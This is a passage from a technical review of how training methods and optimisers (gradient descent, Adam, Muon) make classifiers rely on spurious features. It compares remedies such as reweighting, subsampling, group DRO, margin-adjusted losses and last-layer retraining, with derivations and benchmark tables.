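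The theorem requires the minority share, $1 - p$, to vanish faster than $1/\ln d$ as the number of coordinates grows. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average margin that the spurious feature gives majority points. In the third phase, the spurious weight of a hidden unit changes at each step by approximately

$$\Delta w_{\mathrm{sp}} \approx \eta\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}\left(p - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right).$$

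For large $\bar\gamma$, the bracket is about $e^{-\bar\gamma} - (1-p)$. The third phase ends when $\bar\gamma$ is about $\ln\ln d$, where $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ is $1/\ln d$. The spurious weight therefore keeps growing throughout the phase only if the minority share, $1-p$, is below $1/\ln d$. This threshold is 0.22 for 100 coordinates and 0.07 for a million, but these values are approximate because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. Any fixed minority share, such as 10%, fails the condition once $d$ is large enough.

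With a fixed share, the growth stops when $\bar\gamma = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This closely resembles the statistical skew, where the imbalance between the groups also limits the spurious feature's contribution, but $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ levels off at half that value. The values differ because the logistic loss balances the two groups at the full logarithm when the classifier has learned no invariant feature, and at half of it once the invariant margin is large.

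LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence about fixed minority shares. They ran simulations with 100 coordinates and batches of 5,000. When the minority share was large enough, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several hidden units started to learn XOR at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, but it never fully dropped the spurious feature. Its hidden units had separated into one set that used XOR and another that used the spurious feature.

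They also analysed an idealised network with a single hidden unit. If the spurious weight starts at its equilibrium and the invariant weight starts at a small value $w_0$, the invariant weight catches up after a time of about

$$\frac{\ln\!\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2p(1-p)\,\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where time is again the step size times the number of steps. For $w_0 = 0.001$, this is 18 when the minority share is 10%, 84 when it is 1%, and 571 when it is 0.1%. In this model, more training does eventually let the invariant feature overtake, but the wait becomes long when the minority is rare. The formula ignores interactions between hidden units, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full network as an open problem.

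The result also covers only two-layer networks, binary inputs and one feature of each kind. Practical training reuses examples, so a real network could also fit noise, in addition to the effects in the theorem.

### How the optimiser's norm changes a linear classifier

Engineers often train deep networks with Adam, and increasingly with Muon, instead of plain gradient descent. These optimisers favour margins measured in other norms, so the skews could affect the resulting networks differently.

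Gradient descent depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. Rotating all the inputs therefore doesn't change its predictions, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that their analysis also covers rotated features. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so its result depends on how a feature is spread over the coordinates. On separable data, Adam without the small stability constant in its update rule converges to the classifier whose largest weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) is as small as possible.

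The earlier example with two distances shows what this can do. The nearest majority points are at invariant distance 0.2 and the nearest minority points at distance 1. The table gives the spurious feature's contribution to the output on those minority points, as a fraction of the invariant contribution:

| Features | Least Euclidean norm | Least $\ell_\infty$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| One invariant coordinate, $B = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
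| One invariant coordinate, $B = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 identical invariant coordinates, $B = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Changing the norm can leave reliance on the spurious feature unchanged, double it or cut it to a fifth. The $\ell_\infty$ norm adds no penalty for using many coordinates at once, so it favours whichever feature is spread over more of them. In a photograph, both the invariant feature and the background may occupy many pixels.

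Muon replaces each update to a weight matrix with one whose non-zero singular values all equal 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions. The weights of a linear classifier with one output form a single row, which has only one singular value, so Muon takes steps of fixed length in the same direction as gradient descent with momentum. Any effect of Muon's norm on how much a model relies on spurious features must therefore come from hidden layers or from tasks with several outputs.

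### Adam against stochastic gradient descent in networks

Vasudeva and colleagues argue that Adam makes networks rely less on spurious features. They prove that on a mixture of Gaussian clusters, gradient descent trains a two-layer network to use only one of two informative coordinates, which gives a straight boundary. A simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, trains the network to use both, which gives a bent boundary that makes fewer errors.

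They then compared the full Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in several experiments:

| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, accuracy with colours reversed | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit stacked on a photograph, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Boolean features, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

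In the stacked images, the photograph always matches the label, and the digit matches it in 95% of the training data. Adam did better than SGD, but its worst-group accuracy of 14% was still far below random guessing. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam, so both networks had learned more about the photographs than their original last layers used.

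Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In all these tasks, the spurious feature is simpler than the invariant one. The results are therefore evidence about simplicity bias more than about the two skews, which do not require a difference in complexity.

### Muon can help or hurt

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) dispute the idea that the simplicity bias of SGD is always a disadvantage when there are spurious features. They start from a theory of deep linear networks, stacks of linear layers with no ReLU between them. Gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, and a component of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$. A simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed, so each takes time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If one component is four times as strong as another,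 gradient descent learns the strong one in a quarter of the time it needs for the weak one, while simplified Muon takes twice as long to learn the strong one as the weak one.

One experiment tested this on handwritten digits by adding one bright pixel to each image at a position that indicated the digit. Both the digit's shape and the pixel predicted the label perfectly. The SGD network relied on the shape for most of training, while the Muon network began to use the pixel earlier. When the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the final SGD network followed the shape more often and the final Muon network followed the pixel more often.

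SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps when that feature is the shape and hurts when it is the pixel. The pixel's brightness therefore plays a role similar to that of $B$ in the linear theory, although there is no minority group here. Each network's peak was identified by testing on images without the pixel, so an engineer with only ordinary validation data would not know when to stop training.

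Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, found that the order can also change with the structure of the invariant feature. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 8,192 examples, using SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon. In their vote task, the label is the majority of 17 random signs, so each sign agrees with it only about 60% of the time. A single spurious cue agrees with it about 90% of the time in training and 50% in testing. In their mode task, the label is the product of two signs, and which two depends on the example. The spurious cue there agrees with the label about 65% of the time in training. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs:

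| Optimiser | Votes, cue agrees | Votes, cue disagrees | Modes, cue agrees | Modes, cue disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 98.2% | 35.7% | 90.0% | 81.7% |
| Adam | 96.2% | 38.3% | 81.7% | 72.3% |
| Muon | 99.0% | 24.7% | 90.2% | 83.4% |

Muon relied on the cue most in the vote task, where reversing it changed 74% of Muon's predictions, and least in the mode task, where reversing it changed 7%. When the cue disagreed with the label, Muon beat SGD by only about 2 percentage points on modes and trailed it by 11 points on votes. All three optimisers reached about 80% on votes when Zhang and Liu removed the cue from training, so the networks could learn from the votes.

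The theory of separate components does not clearly predict the vote result. With two classes, the average of the label times the input is a single direction that contains both the cue and all 17 votes, so the cue is not a separate component. The two tasks also differ in cue strength and noise level, and Zhang and Liu caution that they cannot attribute the reversal to the type of invariant feature alone.

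### Noise inputs and batch size

In the mode task, 10% of the examples use the rarest pair of signs. Muon reached 67.6% accuracy on these examples, compared with 55.6% for SGD and 56.0% for Adam. Zhang and Liu then repeated the training with the weights on the background-noise inputs fixed at their random starting values. Accuracy on the rare examples rose to 84.4% for Muon, 84.9% for SGD and 88.6% for Adam, so Muon's advantage disappeared.

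Another of their tasks has no spurious cue, but 3,044 of its 3,124 inputs are irrelevant. Accuracy on its hardest examples was about 50% with all three optimisers, no better than chance. Fixing the weights on the irrelevant inputs raised this to 68–71%. Blanking those inputs only at test time did not help, so the damage happened during training.

Both results fit the noise-fitting account of the geometric skew, in which irrelevant dimensions let a classifier fit rare examples individually instead of learning the invariant feature. The results don't test this account directly, because fixing these weights also changes how the rest of the network trains. In the second task, fixing them removes about 97% of the trainable weights. Zhang and Liu also chose a separate learning rate for each condition. Fixing the right weights requires knowing in advance which inputs are irrelevant, which is rarely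 possible with photographs.

Batch size can matter as well as the update rule. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training as a competition between a part of the network that uses the spurious feature and a part that uses the invariant one. In their model, gradient descent on the full dataset favours the spurious part, while the randomness of small batches favours the invariant part. The model assumes that the network contains these two separate parts, much like the two sets of hidden units in the XOR simulations.

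In experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it. But for a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches also mean more training steps, and under a statistical skew the extra steps alone can reduce this reliance. A fair comparison of batch sizes should therefore match the number of steps.

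## Choosing a remedy when the groups are labelled

An engineer who knows the animal and the background in every training photograph can assign each photograph to the majority or the minority group. Several remedies use these group labels. Some remove only the statistical skew and others also remove the geometric skew, so the choice depends on which skew is causing the problem.

### Reweighting and oversampling

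The simplest remedy is to give minority points a larger weight in the loss, or sample them more often, until both groups count equally. In the hundred cow and camel photographs, each minority photograph would get a weight of 9. This sets the effective $p$ to 0.5, which removes the statistical skew.

Like copying examples, reweighting does not change the max-margin classifier. Under the exponential loss, multiplying a point's loss by 9 has the same effect as lowering its margin by $\ln 9$, about 2.2, because $9e^{-m} = e^{-(m - 2.2)}$. This shift matters a lot when margins are around 1, but on separable data the margins keep growing, so it matters less and less.

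In the example with invariant distances of 0.2 and 1, a reweighted classifier ignores the spurious feature at first, but with further training it approaches the same limit as an unweighted one. An engineer who reweights the groups therefore has to stop training early, penalise large weights, or use a model too small to fit all the data.

In their 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues varied the width of the CelebA networks from 1 to 96. They repeated the test on Waterbirds by fitting logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed pretrained network. With equally weighted groups, large models did worse on the worst group of both datasets:

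| Dataset | Best model | Its worst-group training error | Its worst-group test error | Test error of models that fit all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so anyone looking only at the average would have chosen a large model. Reweighting helped the small models, since without it the worst-group error was high at every size. A stronger penalty on the model's weights also lowered the worst-group error of large models, but raised their average error somewhat. This fits the linear account, because a penalty keeps the margins small enough for the example weights in the loss to matter.

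They also proved a version of this result for a linear model with noisy features. Suppose at least 2,000 of every 2,001 points belong to the majority and the spurious feature is almost noiseless. The max-margin classifier then mislabels at least two thirds of its worst group if it has enough noise coordinates to memorise individual points. A reweighted classifier with no noise coordinates can keep that error below a quarter.

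Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), introduced in the same paper as Waterbirds, gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. On separable data it has the same weakness as fixed weights, because changing the weights by any bounded factor shifts the margins by only a bounded amount.

### Subsampling

Subsampling discards points at random until all groups are the same size. The groups then have equal weight in the loss and equal numbers of distinct examples, so this remedy acts on both skews. If a few extreme points determine the boundary, subsampling also brings the two groups' extremes closer together, as in the analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues.

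Subsampling removes the geometric skew only on average. In the version of the hundred photographs with two animals at odd angles, it keeps 5 of the 45 cows on grass and 5 of the 45 camels on sand. The probability that it discards both of those two photographs is $(8/9)^2$, or 79%. If either one remains, so does some geometric skew.

Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling reverses the effect of model size, so that larger models do better on the worst group. On CelebA, the large model trained on the subsample beat the best reweighted model by about 10 points on the worst group. Its average error was about the same (11.1% against 11.3%), even though it trained on far fewer photographs. On Waterbirds, the subsample contained 4.6% of the images.

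Idrissi and colleagues also tested group DRO on their four benchmarks and measured how much each remedy depends on tuning. The table gives averages over the four datasets:

| | Reweighting groups | Subsampling groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| Points lost without early stopping or a strong weight penalty | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| Points lost without group labels in the validation set | 17.2 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
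| Minutes per epoch | 33 | 5 | 39 |

The second row closely matches the linear theory. Reweighting and group DRO work only if something keeps the classifier from reaching its limit, while subsampling changes the limit. The third row shows that choosing the training settings and stopping point also requires group labels. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because it is fast and needs little tuning.

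They also suggest that reweighting with early stopping works because it resembles subsampling. The sampler draws equally from every group, so it has drawn only part of the largest groups by the time training stops. They put this share at 44% for CelebA after three epochs, but their formula gives 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three. The resemblance is thus weaker than they suggest.

Subsampling can discard too much data. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%, more than 8 points above both reweighting and subsampling. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, the spurious feature, so most pairs cannot cause the classifier to rely on negation. Subsampling nevertheless reduces the training set from 206,175 pairs to 9,126. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that simple balancing works best when the spurious correlation covers most of the data.

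The result also depends on whether the engineer balances classes or groups. LaBonte and colleagues found that subsampling the classes instead of the groups lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. There are 3.31 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so equalising the classes reduces the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. On CelebA, the only small group is in the smaller class, so balancing the classes removes none of it.

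A small balanced subset can still produce a poor classifier. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied ways of shrinking a training set on ten datasets. As random subsets of Waterbirds shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Some selection methods weakened the spurious correlation by favouring difficult examples, but did not reliably make the classifier more robust. An engineer who subsamples should therefore choose at random within each group.

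### What newer comparisons add

Published results for the same remedy differ widely. For group DRO on Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 87.1%, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4%, and *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) gives 73.8%.

The 2026 comparison is still useful because it fine-tuned the same network, a ResNet-50, with each method. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8% on Waterbirds and from 39.6% to 47.0% on CelebA. Reweighting did not raise it on either dataset. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised it further than group DRO did. A remedy's gain depends heavily on the baseline, and the low starting accuracies here suggest a training recipe quite different from that of Idrissi and colleagues, who reached 85.5% on Waterbirds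 by tuning ordinary training.

### Requiring larger margins from the minority

It is also possible to remove the geometric skew without discarding data. Nagarajan and colleagues proposed a "balanced" max-margin classifier, which multiplies the margins of minority points by a constant $c$ below 1 before looking for the smallest margin. This makes the minority artificially harder to separate. The problem becomes

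$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \|\mathbf{w}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y\,h(\mathbf{x}) \ge 1 \text{ (majority)}, \quad y\,h(\mathbf{x}) \ge \tfrac{1}{c} \text{ (minority)}.$$

They require only that $c$ be "sufficiently small". The example with distances 0.2 and 1 shows why this is not a safe rule. With $B = 1$, the nearest points require

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.2\,w_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{sp}} &\ge 1 \quad \text{(majority)},\\
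w_{\mathrm{inv}} - w_{\mathrm{sp}} &\ge 1/c \quad \text{(minority)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The smallest-norm solution satisfies both with equality for every $c$ in this table:

| $c$ | $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ | $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ | New points the classifier mislabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1.67 | 0.67 | spurious feature disagrees, distance below 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | spurious feature disagrees, distance below 0.2 |
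| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | −0.83 | spurious feature agrees, distance below 0.09 |

At $c = 0.2$ the classifier ignores the spurious feature. At $c = 0.1$ it relies on the feature again, but in the opposite direction, so a cow on grass is now harder to recognise than a cow on sand. Replacing 0.2 with a general distance $\kappa$ gives

$$w_{\mathrm{sp}} = \frac{1 - \kappa/c}{1 + \kappa},$$

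which is zero only at $c = \kappa$. The overcorrection does limited damage in this example. However small $c$ is, the classifier mislabels only points that are closer to the boundary than any in the training set, as long as the spurious feature keeps its training size.

### Putting the margins into the loss

A loss function can produce the same classifier through ordinary gradient descent. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed the vector-scaling (VS) loss, which Kini, Thrampoulidis and two colleagues had proposed in 2021 for imbalanced data. For a point with margin $m$ in group $g$, it is

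$$\omega_g \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_g m + \iota_g}\right).$$

Each group has a weight $\omega_g$, a multiplicative factor $\Delta_g$ and an additive term $\iota_g$. On separable data, gradient descent converges in direction to the least-norm classifier that satisfies $\Delta_g m \ge 1$ for every point. This is the balanced classifier of Nagarajan and colleagues, with $c$ equal to the minority's $\Delta_g$ divided by the majority's.

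The additive terms do not affect this limit. In the exponential version of the loss, $\omega_g e^{-\Delta_g m + \iota_g}$ equals $(\omega_g e^{\iota_g})\,e^{-\Delta_g m}$, so an additive term only rescales the group's weight. The effect of a multiplicative factor, however, grows with the margin.

Behnia and colleagues proved this for data in which the invariant and spurious features both have Gaussian noise. The number of dimensions $d$ must be at least proportional to $n^2 \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training points, and the invariant feature must be at least as strong as the spurious one. If each group's factor is roughly proportional to its size and the other terms are suitably chosen, the worst-group error is at most

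$$Q\!\left(\frac{a R}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution, $a$ is a constant and $R$ measures the combined strength of the two features. The error goes to zero if $R$ grows faster than $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the imbalance between the groups. With additive terms and weights only, they proved that the error stays above a fixed level when the imbalance is large and the two features are equally strong.

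Their numerical example of this contrast is impossible, because it sets $n = d^{1/8}$ and the ratio of majority to minority points to $d^{5/16}$, which leaves less than one minority point. The contrast still holds, since $n = d^{0.4}$, $R = d^{0.55}$ and a ratio of $d^{0.25}$ meet all the conditions. They also ran simulations with 200 training points, only a handful of them in the minority. The error fell as the dimension grew when they used multiplicative factors, but not when they used additive terms alone.

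### Choosing the factors

Setting the factors in proportion to group size works in this model because the classifier fits each point mainly through that point's noise. Every training point sits exactly at the margin required for its group. Since the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, the classifier is approximately a sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label and its required margin. If the required margin is 1 for 90 majority points and 9 for 10 minority points, each group's margins add up to 90, so the two groups' effects on the spurious weight cancel.

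The same rule fails when a few points near the boundary cause the skew. In the example with distances 0.2 and 1, with nine majority points for every minority point, the rule sets $c$ to 1/9 instead of the correct 0.2, which gives a spurious weight of −0.67. Conversely, setting $c = \kappa$ fails when noise fitting causes the skew. At $p = 0.9$, $\kappa$ would be about 0.32, and the correction would be too weak. An engineer who does not know the cause should tune $c$ using each group's accuracy on validation data. If majority accuracy falls below minority accuracy as $c$ decreases, $c$ may be too small.

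The additive terms are still useful early in training. With a 9:1 imbalance, multiplicative factors proportional to group size make each minority point's initial pull a ninth as strong as a majority point's, so the majority's total pull is 81 times the minority's instead of 9 times. The condition in Behnia and colleagues' theorem gives each minority point an extra weight of 81, through either $\omega_g$ or $\iota_g$, which makes the two totals equal. The weights and additive terms remove the statistical skew, and the multiplicative factors remove the geometric skew.

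### Retraining only the last layer

The remedies above retrain the whole model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper method called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the earlier layers fixed.
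3. Take held-out data with group labels and subsample it so that all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression.

They repeated the last two steps with ten random subsets and averaged the resulting weights, so the result depends less on which points the subsampling keeps. They also used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, because the balanced set was small relative to the number of features. Both choices make it harder for the new layer to fit individual examples using irrelevant features.

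| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, last layer retrained | Average accuracy, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

Retraining the last layer matched group DRO on three of the four datasets, using group labels only for the held-out data. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the theory of geometric and statistical skews applies directly to this step.

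The method assumes that the earlier layers have learned the invariant feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without minority images reached 38.4% on the originals but 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, although pretraining on a large image collection probably helped.

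The assumption failed on a harder task without pretraining. In stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, the digit was the spurious feature and the photograph of a car or truck was the invariant one. A new last layer could use the photographs almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them.

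Retraining the last layer can also give only part of the benefit of retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes and counted how often the prediction followed the shape. An ordinary network's prediction did so 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) similarly found that on medical data, last-layer retraining could improve performance on the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

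### Why balance matters, and when weights are better

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining sometimes helps even when the held-out data are imbalanced. They first suspected that the new layer converges to a more robust max-margin classifier, but they found that convergence was extremely slow and that the smallest margin did not predict group accuracy well. Retraining on fresh data gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but a large improvement when the held-out set was better balanced.

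An engineer can also balance the held-out set with weights instead of discarding part of it. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for two Gaussian classes that overlap, using the squared loss. Let $\pi$ be the minority class's share of the data and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of points. The weight on minority points that equalises the two classes' errors is

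$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second corrects for limited data. If 20% of the points are in the minority and there are five points per feature, the usual weight is 4 but the formula gives 7. With a weight of 7 and class means at a distance of 2 from the origin, the predicted error is 5.5% on each class. With subsampling it is 9.1%, because subsampling discards 60% of the data.

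The formula works only if $\delta < 2\pi$, meaning a balanced subsample would contain more points than there are features. Beyond that limit, no finite weight can equalise the errors. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, so the formula would need more than 1,024 minority points. The requirement may be milder in practice, since image features vary mostly in a few directions. Stromberg and colleagues replace the number of features with an effective dimension. On CelebA photographs labelled by hair texture, they confirmed that smaller retraining sets need larger weights.

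Their results are for classes, but the same approach extends to groups. In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) also argue that the usual weights are wrong for small datasets, because they don't account for how much the fitted classifier varies from sample to sample. They choose the weights and the classifier together. This significantly improved existing methods for retraining the last layer.

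Weighting is therefore the better choice when the classifier cannot fit all the data, because weights then change the classifier that training converges to, and subsampling would discard useful information. When the data are separable, so that the classifier can fit them all, weights only delay its reliance on the spurious feature, and the engineer needs subsampling or group-dependent margins.

| Remedy | Skew removed | Group labels needed | Typical failure |
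|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or oversampling | Statistical | Training and validation data | Reliance returns if a model that can fit all the data trains too long |
| Group DRO | Statistical | Training and validation data | Same as reweighting, and slower to train |
| Subsampling | Both, on average | Training and validation data | Too few examples left to learn the invariant feature |
| Multiplicative margin factors | Geometric; both if combined with weights | Training and validation data | Factors too extreme, so the reliance reverses |
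| Retraining the last layer on a balanced subset | Both, in the last layer only | Held-out data only | Earlier layers have not learned the invariant feature |

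## Choosing a remedy when the groups are not labelled

Every remedy in the previous section requires someone to record the spurious feature, such as the ground in each photograph, for at least part of the data. Often nobody has done this, or nobody knows which feature is spurious. In that case, an engineer can either speed up training, so that the classifier gets closer to its max-margin limit, or use a method that changes the limit. Speeding up training can help only with the statistical skew.

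### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights, $\tau\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$, to the loss. Nagarajan and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for the statistical skew because it needs no group labels. They argued that it speeds up convergence exponentially, so that training reaches the max-margin solution in polynomial time.

With a penalty, the loss has a finite optimum, and the strength of the penalty determines how much that optimum relies on the spurious feature. On the four points with $B = 1$ and the exponential loss, the two margins at the optimum satisfy

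$$m_{\mathrm{maj}}\,e^{m_{\mathrm{maj}}} = \frac{p}{\tau}, \qquad m_{\mathrm{min}}\,e^{m_{\mathrm{min}}} = \frac{1-p}{\tau}.$$

The table gives the resulting ratio $w_{\mathrm{sp}}/w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ at $p = 0.9$, along with the ratio for the example with invariant distances of 0.2 and 1:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Four points ($\kappa = 1$) | Distances 0.2 and 1 ($\kappa = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 2.86 |
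| 1 | 0.71 | 2.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

A weak penalty therefore helps, but it cannot reduce reliance on the spurious feature below the level set by the geometric skew. Soudry and colleagues likewise note that a non-vanishing penalty generally does not produce a max-margin classifier.

A strong penalty does the opposite of what Nagarajan and colleagues intended. It keeps all the margins close to zero, so every point pulls on the weights about equally. Setting the gradient to zero then gives

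$$\mathbf{w} \approx \frac{1}{2\tau}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

under the exponential loss, and half of this under the logistic loss. The average of label times input is also the direction of the first gradient step, where the statistical skew has its full effect. In the simulations of Puli and colleagues, with $B = 10$ and a 90% correlation, this direction gives the spurious feature 8 times the weight of the invariant one and 80 times its contribution to the output. This explains why larger penalties lowered their test accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues used strong penalties successfully, they had also weighted the groups equally, which removes the spurious feature from the average.

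Training approaches the penalised optimum exponentially fast, but that optimum is close to the max-margin direction only if the penalty is tiny. Reducing the ratio to 0.10 on the four points takes a penalty of about a millionth, and gradient descent with small, fixed steps then needs a training time of roughly 100,000, about the same as without a penalty. The speedup comes from combining a weak penalty with a solver that uses the curvature of the loss, as standard logistic regression software does.

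### Normalised gradients and other fast methods

Normalised gradient descent divides each gradient by the current loss, so the steps keep roughly the same length instead of shrinking. On the four points, the invariant weight then grows at a constant rate of 1, while the spurious weight still levels off at 1.10 for $p = 0.9$. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls to 0.05 at a training time of 22, or 22,000 steps with a step size of 0.001. Without normalisation, this takes a training time of 5.8 billion.

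Wang, Min and Wu (2023), in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling*, compared the known rates and added a faster method. Nacson and colleagues had earlier proved a rate for normalised steps that shrink over time. The table shows how the gap between the classifier's margin and the largest possible margin shrinks with the number of steps $t$, when both classifiers have weights of length 1:

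| Method | Gap after $t$ steps, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $1/\ln t$ |
| Normalised, step size $1/\sqrt{t+1}$ | $\ln t/\sqrt{t}$ |
| Normalised, fixed step size | $1/t$ |
| Normalised with a form of momentum | $1/t^2$ |
| Progressive rescaling | $e^{-ct}$ for some $c > 0$ |

Wang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the data, the direction of the weights cannot converge faster than $1/\ln t$ for gradient descent or $1/t$ for normalised gradient descent. Neither method shrinks the spurious weight on the four points, so the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls only as fast as the invariant weight grows.

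Progressive rescaling gets around this by occasionally multiplying all the weights by a constant. Suppose the weights are (11, 1.1), where the second is the spurious weight. Doubling them to (22, 2.2) changes no predictions, but it puts the spurious weight above its equilibrium, and a few normalised steps bring it back to about 1.1. This halves the ratio of the spurious weight to the other weight, and repeating the process halves it again.

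For a linear classifier, an engineer can also solve the max-margin problem directly. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) reports experiments in which the batch perceptron outperformed earlier methods that reach the max-margin classifier indirectly through a loss. The batch perceptron is a simple method that repeatedly increases the smallest margin.

All these methods reach the same limit, so in the example with distances 0.2 and 1 they would only bring the ratio to 0.40 sooner. If the classifier has been using noise to fit the minority, faster convergence could make the classifier worse. Without group labels, the engineer cannot measure $\kappa$ to check for this in advance.

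### Equal margins

Puli and colleagues proposed changing the classifier that training converges to. If the invariant feature equals the label, a classifier that uses only this feature gives every training point the same margin. A max-margin classifier can give points unequal margins, which lets it use noise to fit the minority points.

They proved that equal margins prevent this in their noisy version of the four-point task if the number of dimensions $d$ is smaller than the number of training points $n$. With probability 1, a linear classifier that gives every point the same positive margin $b$ has $w_{\mathrm{inv}} = b$ and no weight on anything else.

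Subtracting the contributions of the invariant and spurious features from $b$ shows that the noise must contribute exactly $b - w_{\mathrm{inv}} - B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ to the margin of every majority point and $b - w_{\mathrm{inv}} + B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ to that of every minority point. There are more points than weights, and the noise is random, so no non-zero noise weights can satisfy all these equations. Both expressions must therefore be zero, which gives $w_{\mathrm{sp}} = 0$ and $w_{\mathrm{inv}} = b$. If $d$ is larger than $n$, the noise can equalise the margins in many ways and the theorem no longer applies.

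To encourage equal margins, Puli and colleagues used losses that fall as a point's margin grows, up to a threshold, and then rise. One of them, the $\sigma$-damped loss, is

$$\ell(m) = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-m\,(1 - \sigma(m/T))}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where the constant $T$ sets the target margin. With $T = 1$, the loss is 0.69 at margin 0, 0.56 at margin 1.28 and 0.62 at margin 3. The minimum is at $m = 1.278\,T$. (The main text of the paper puts it at $0.278\,T$, which is the largest value that the damped margin can take.)

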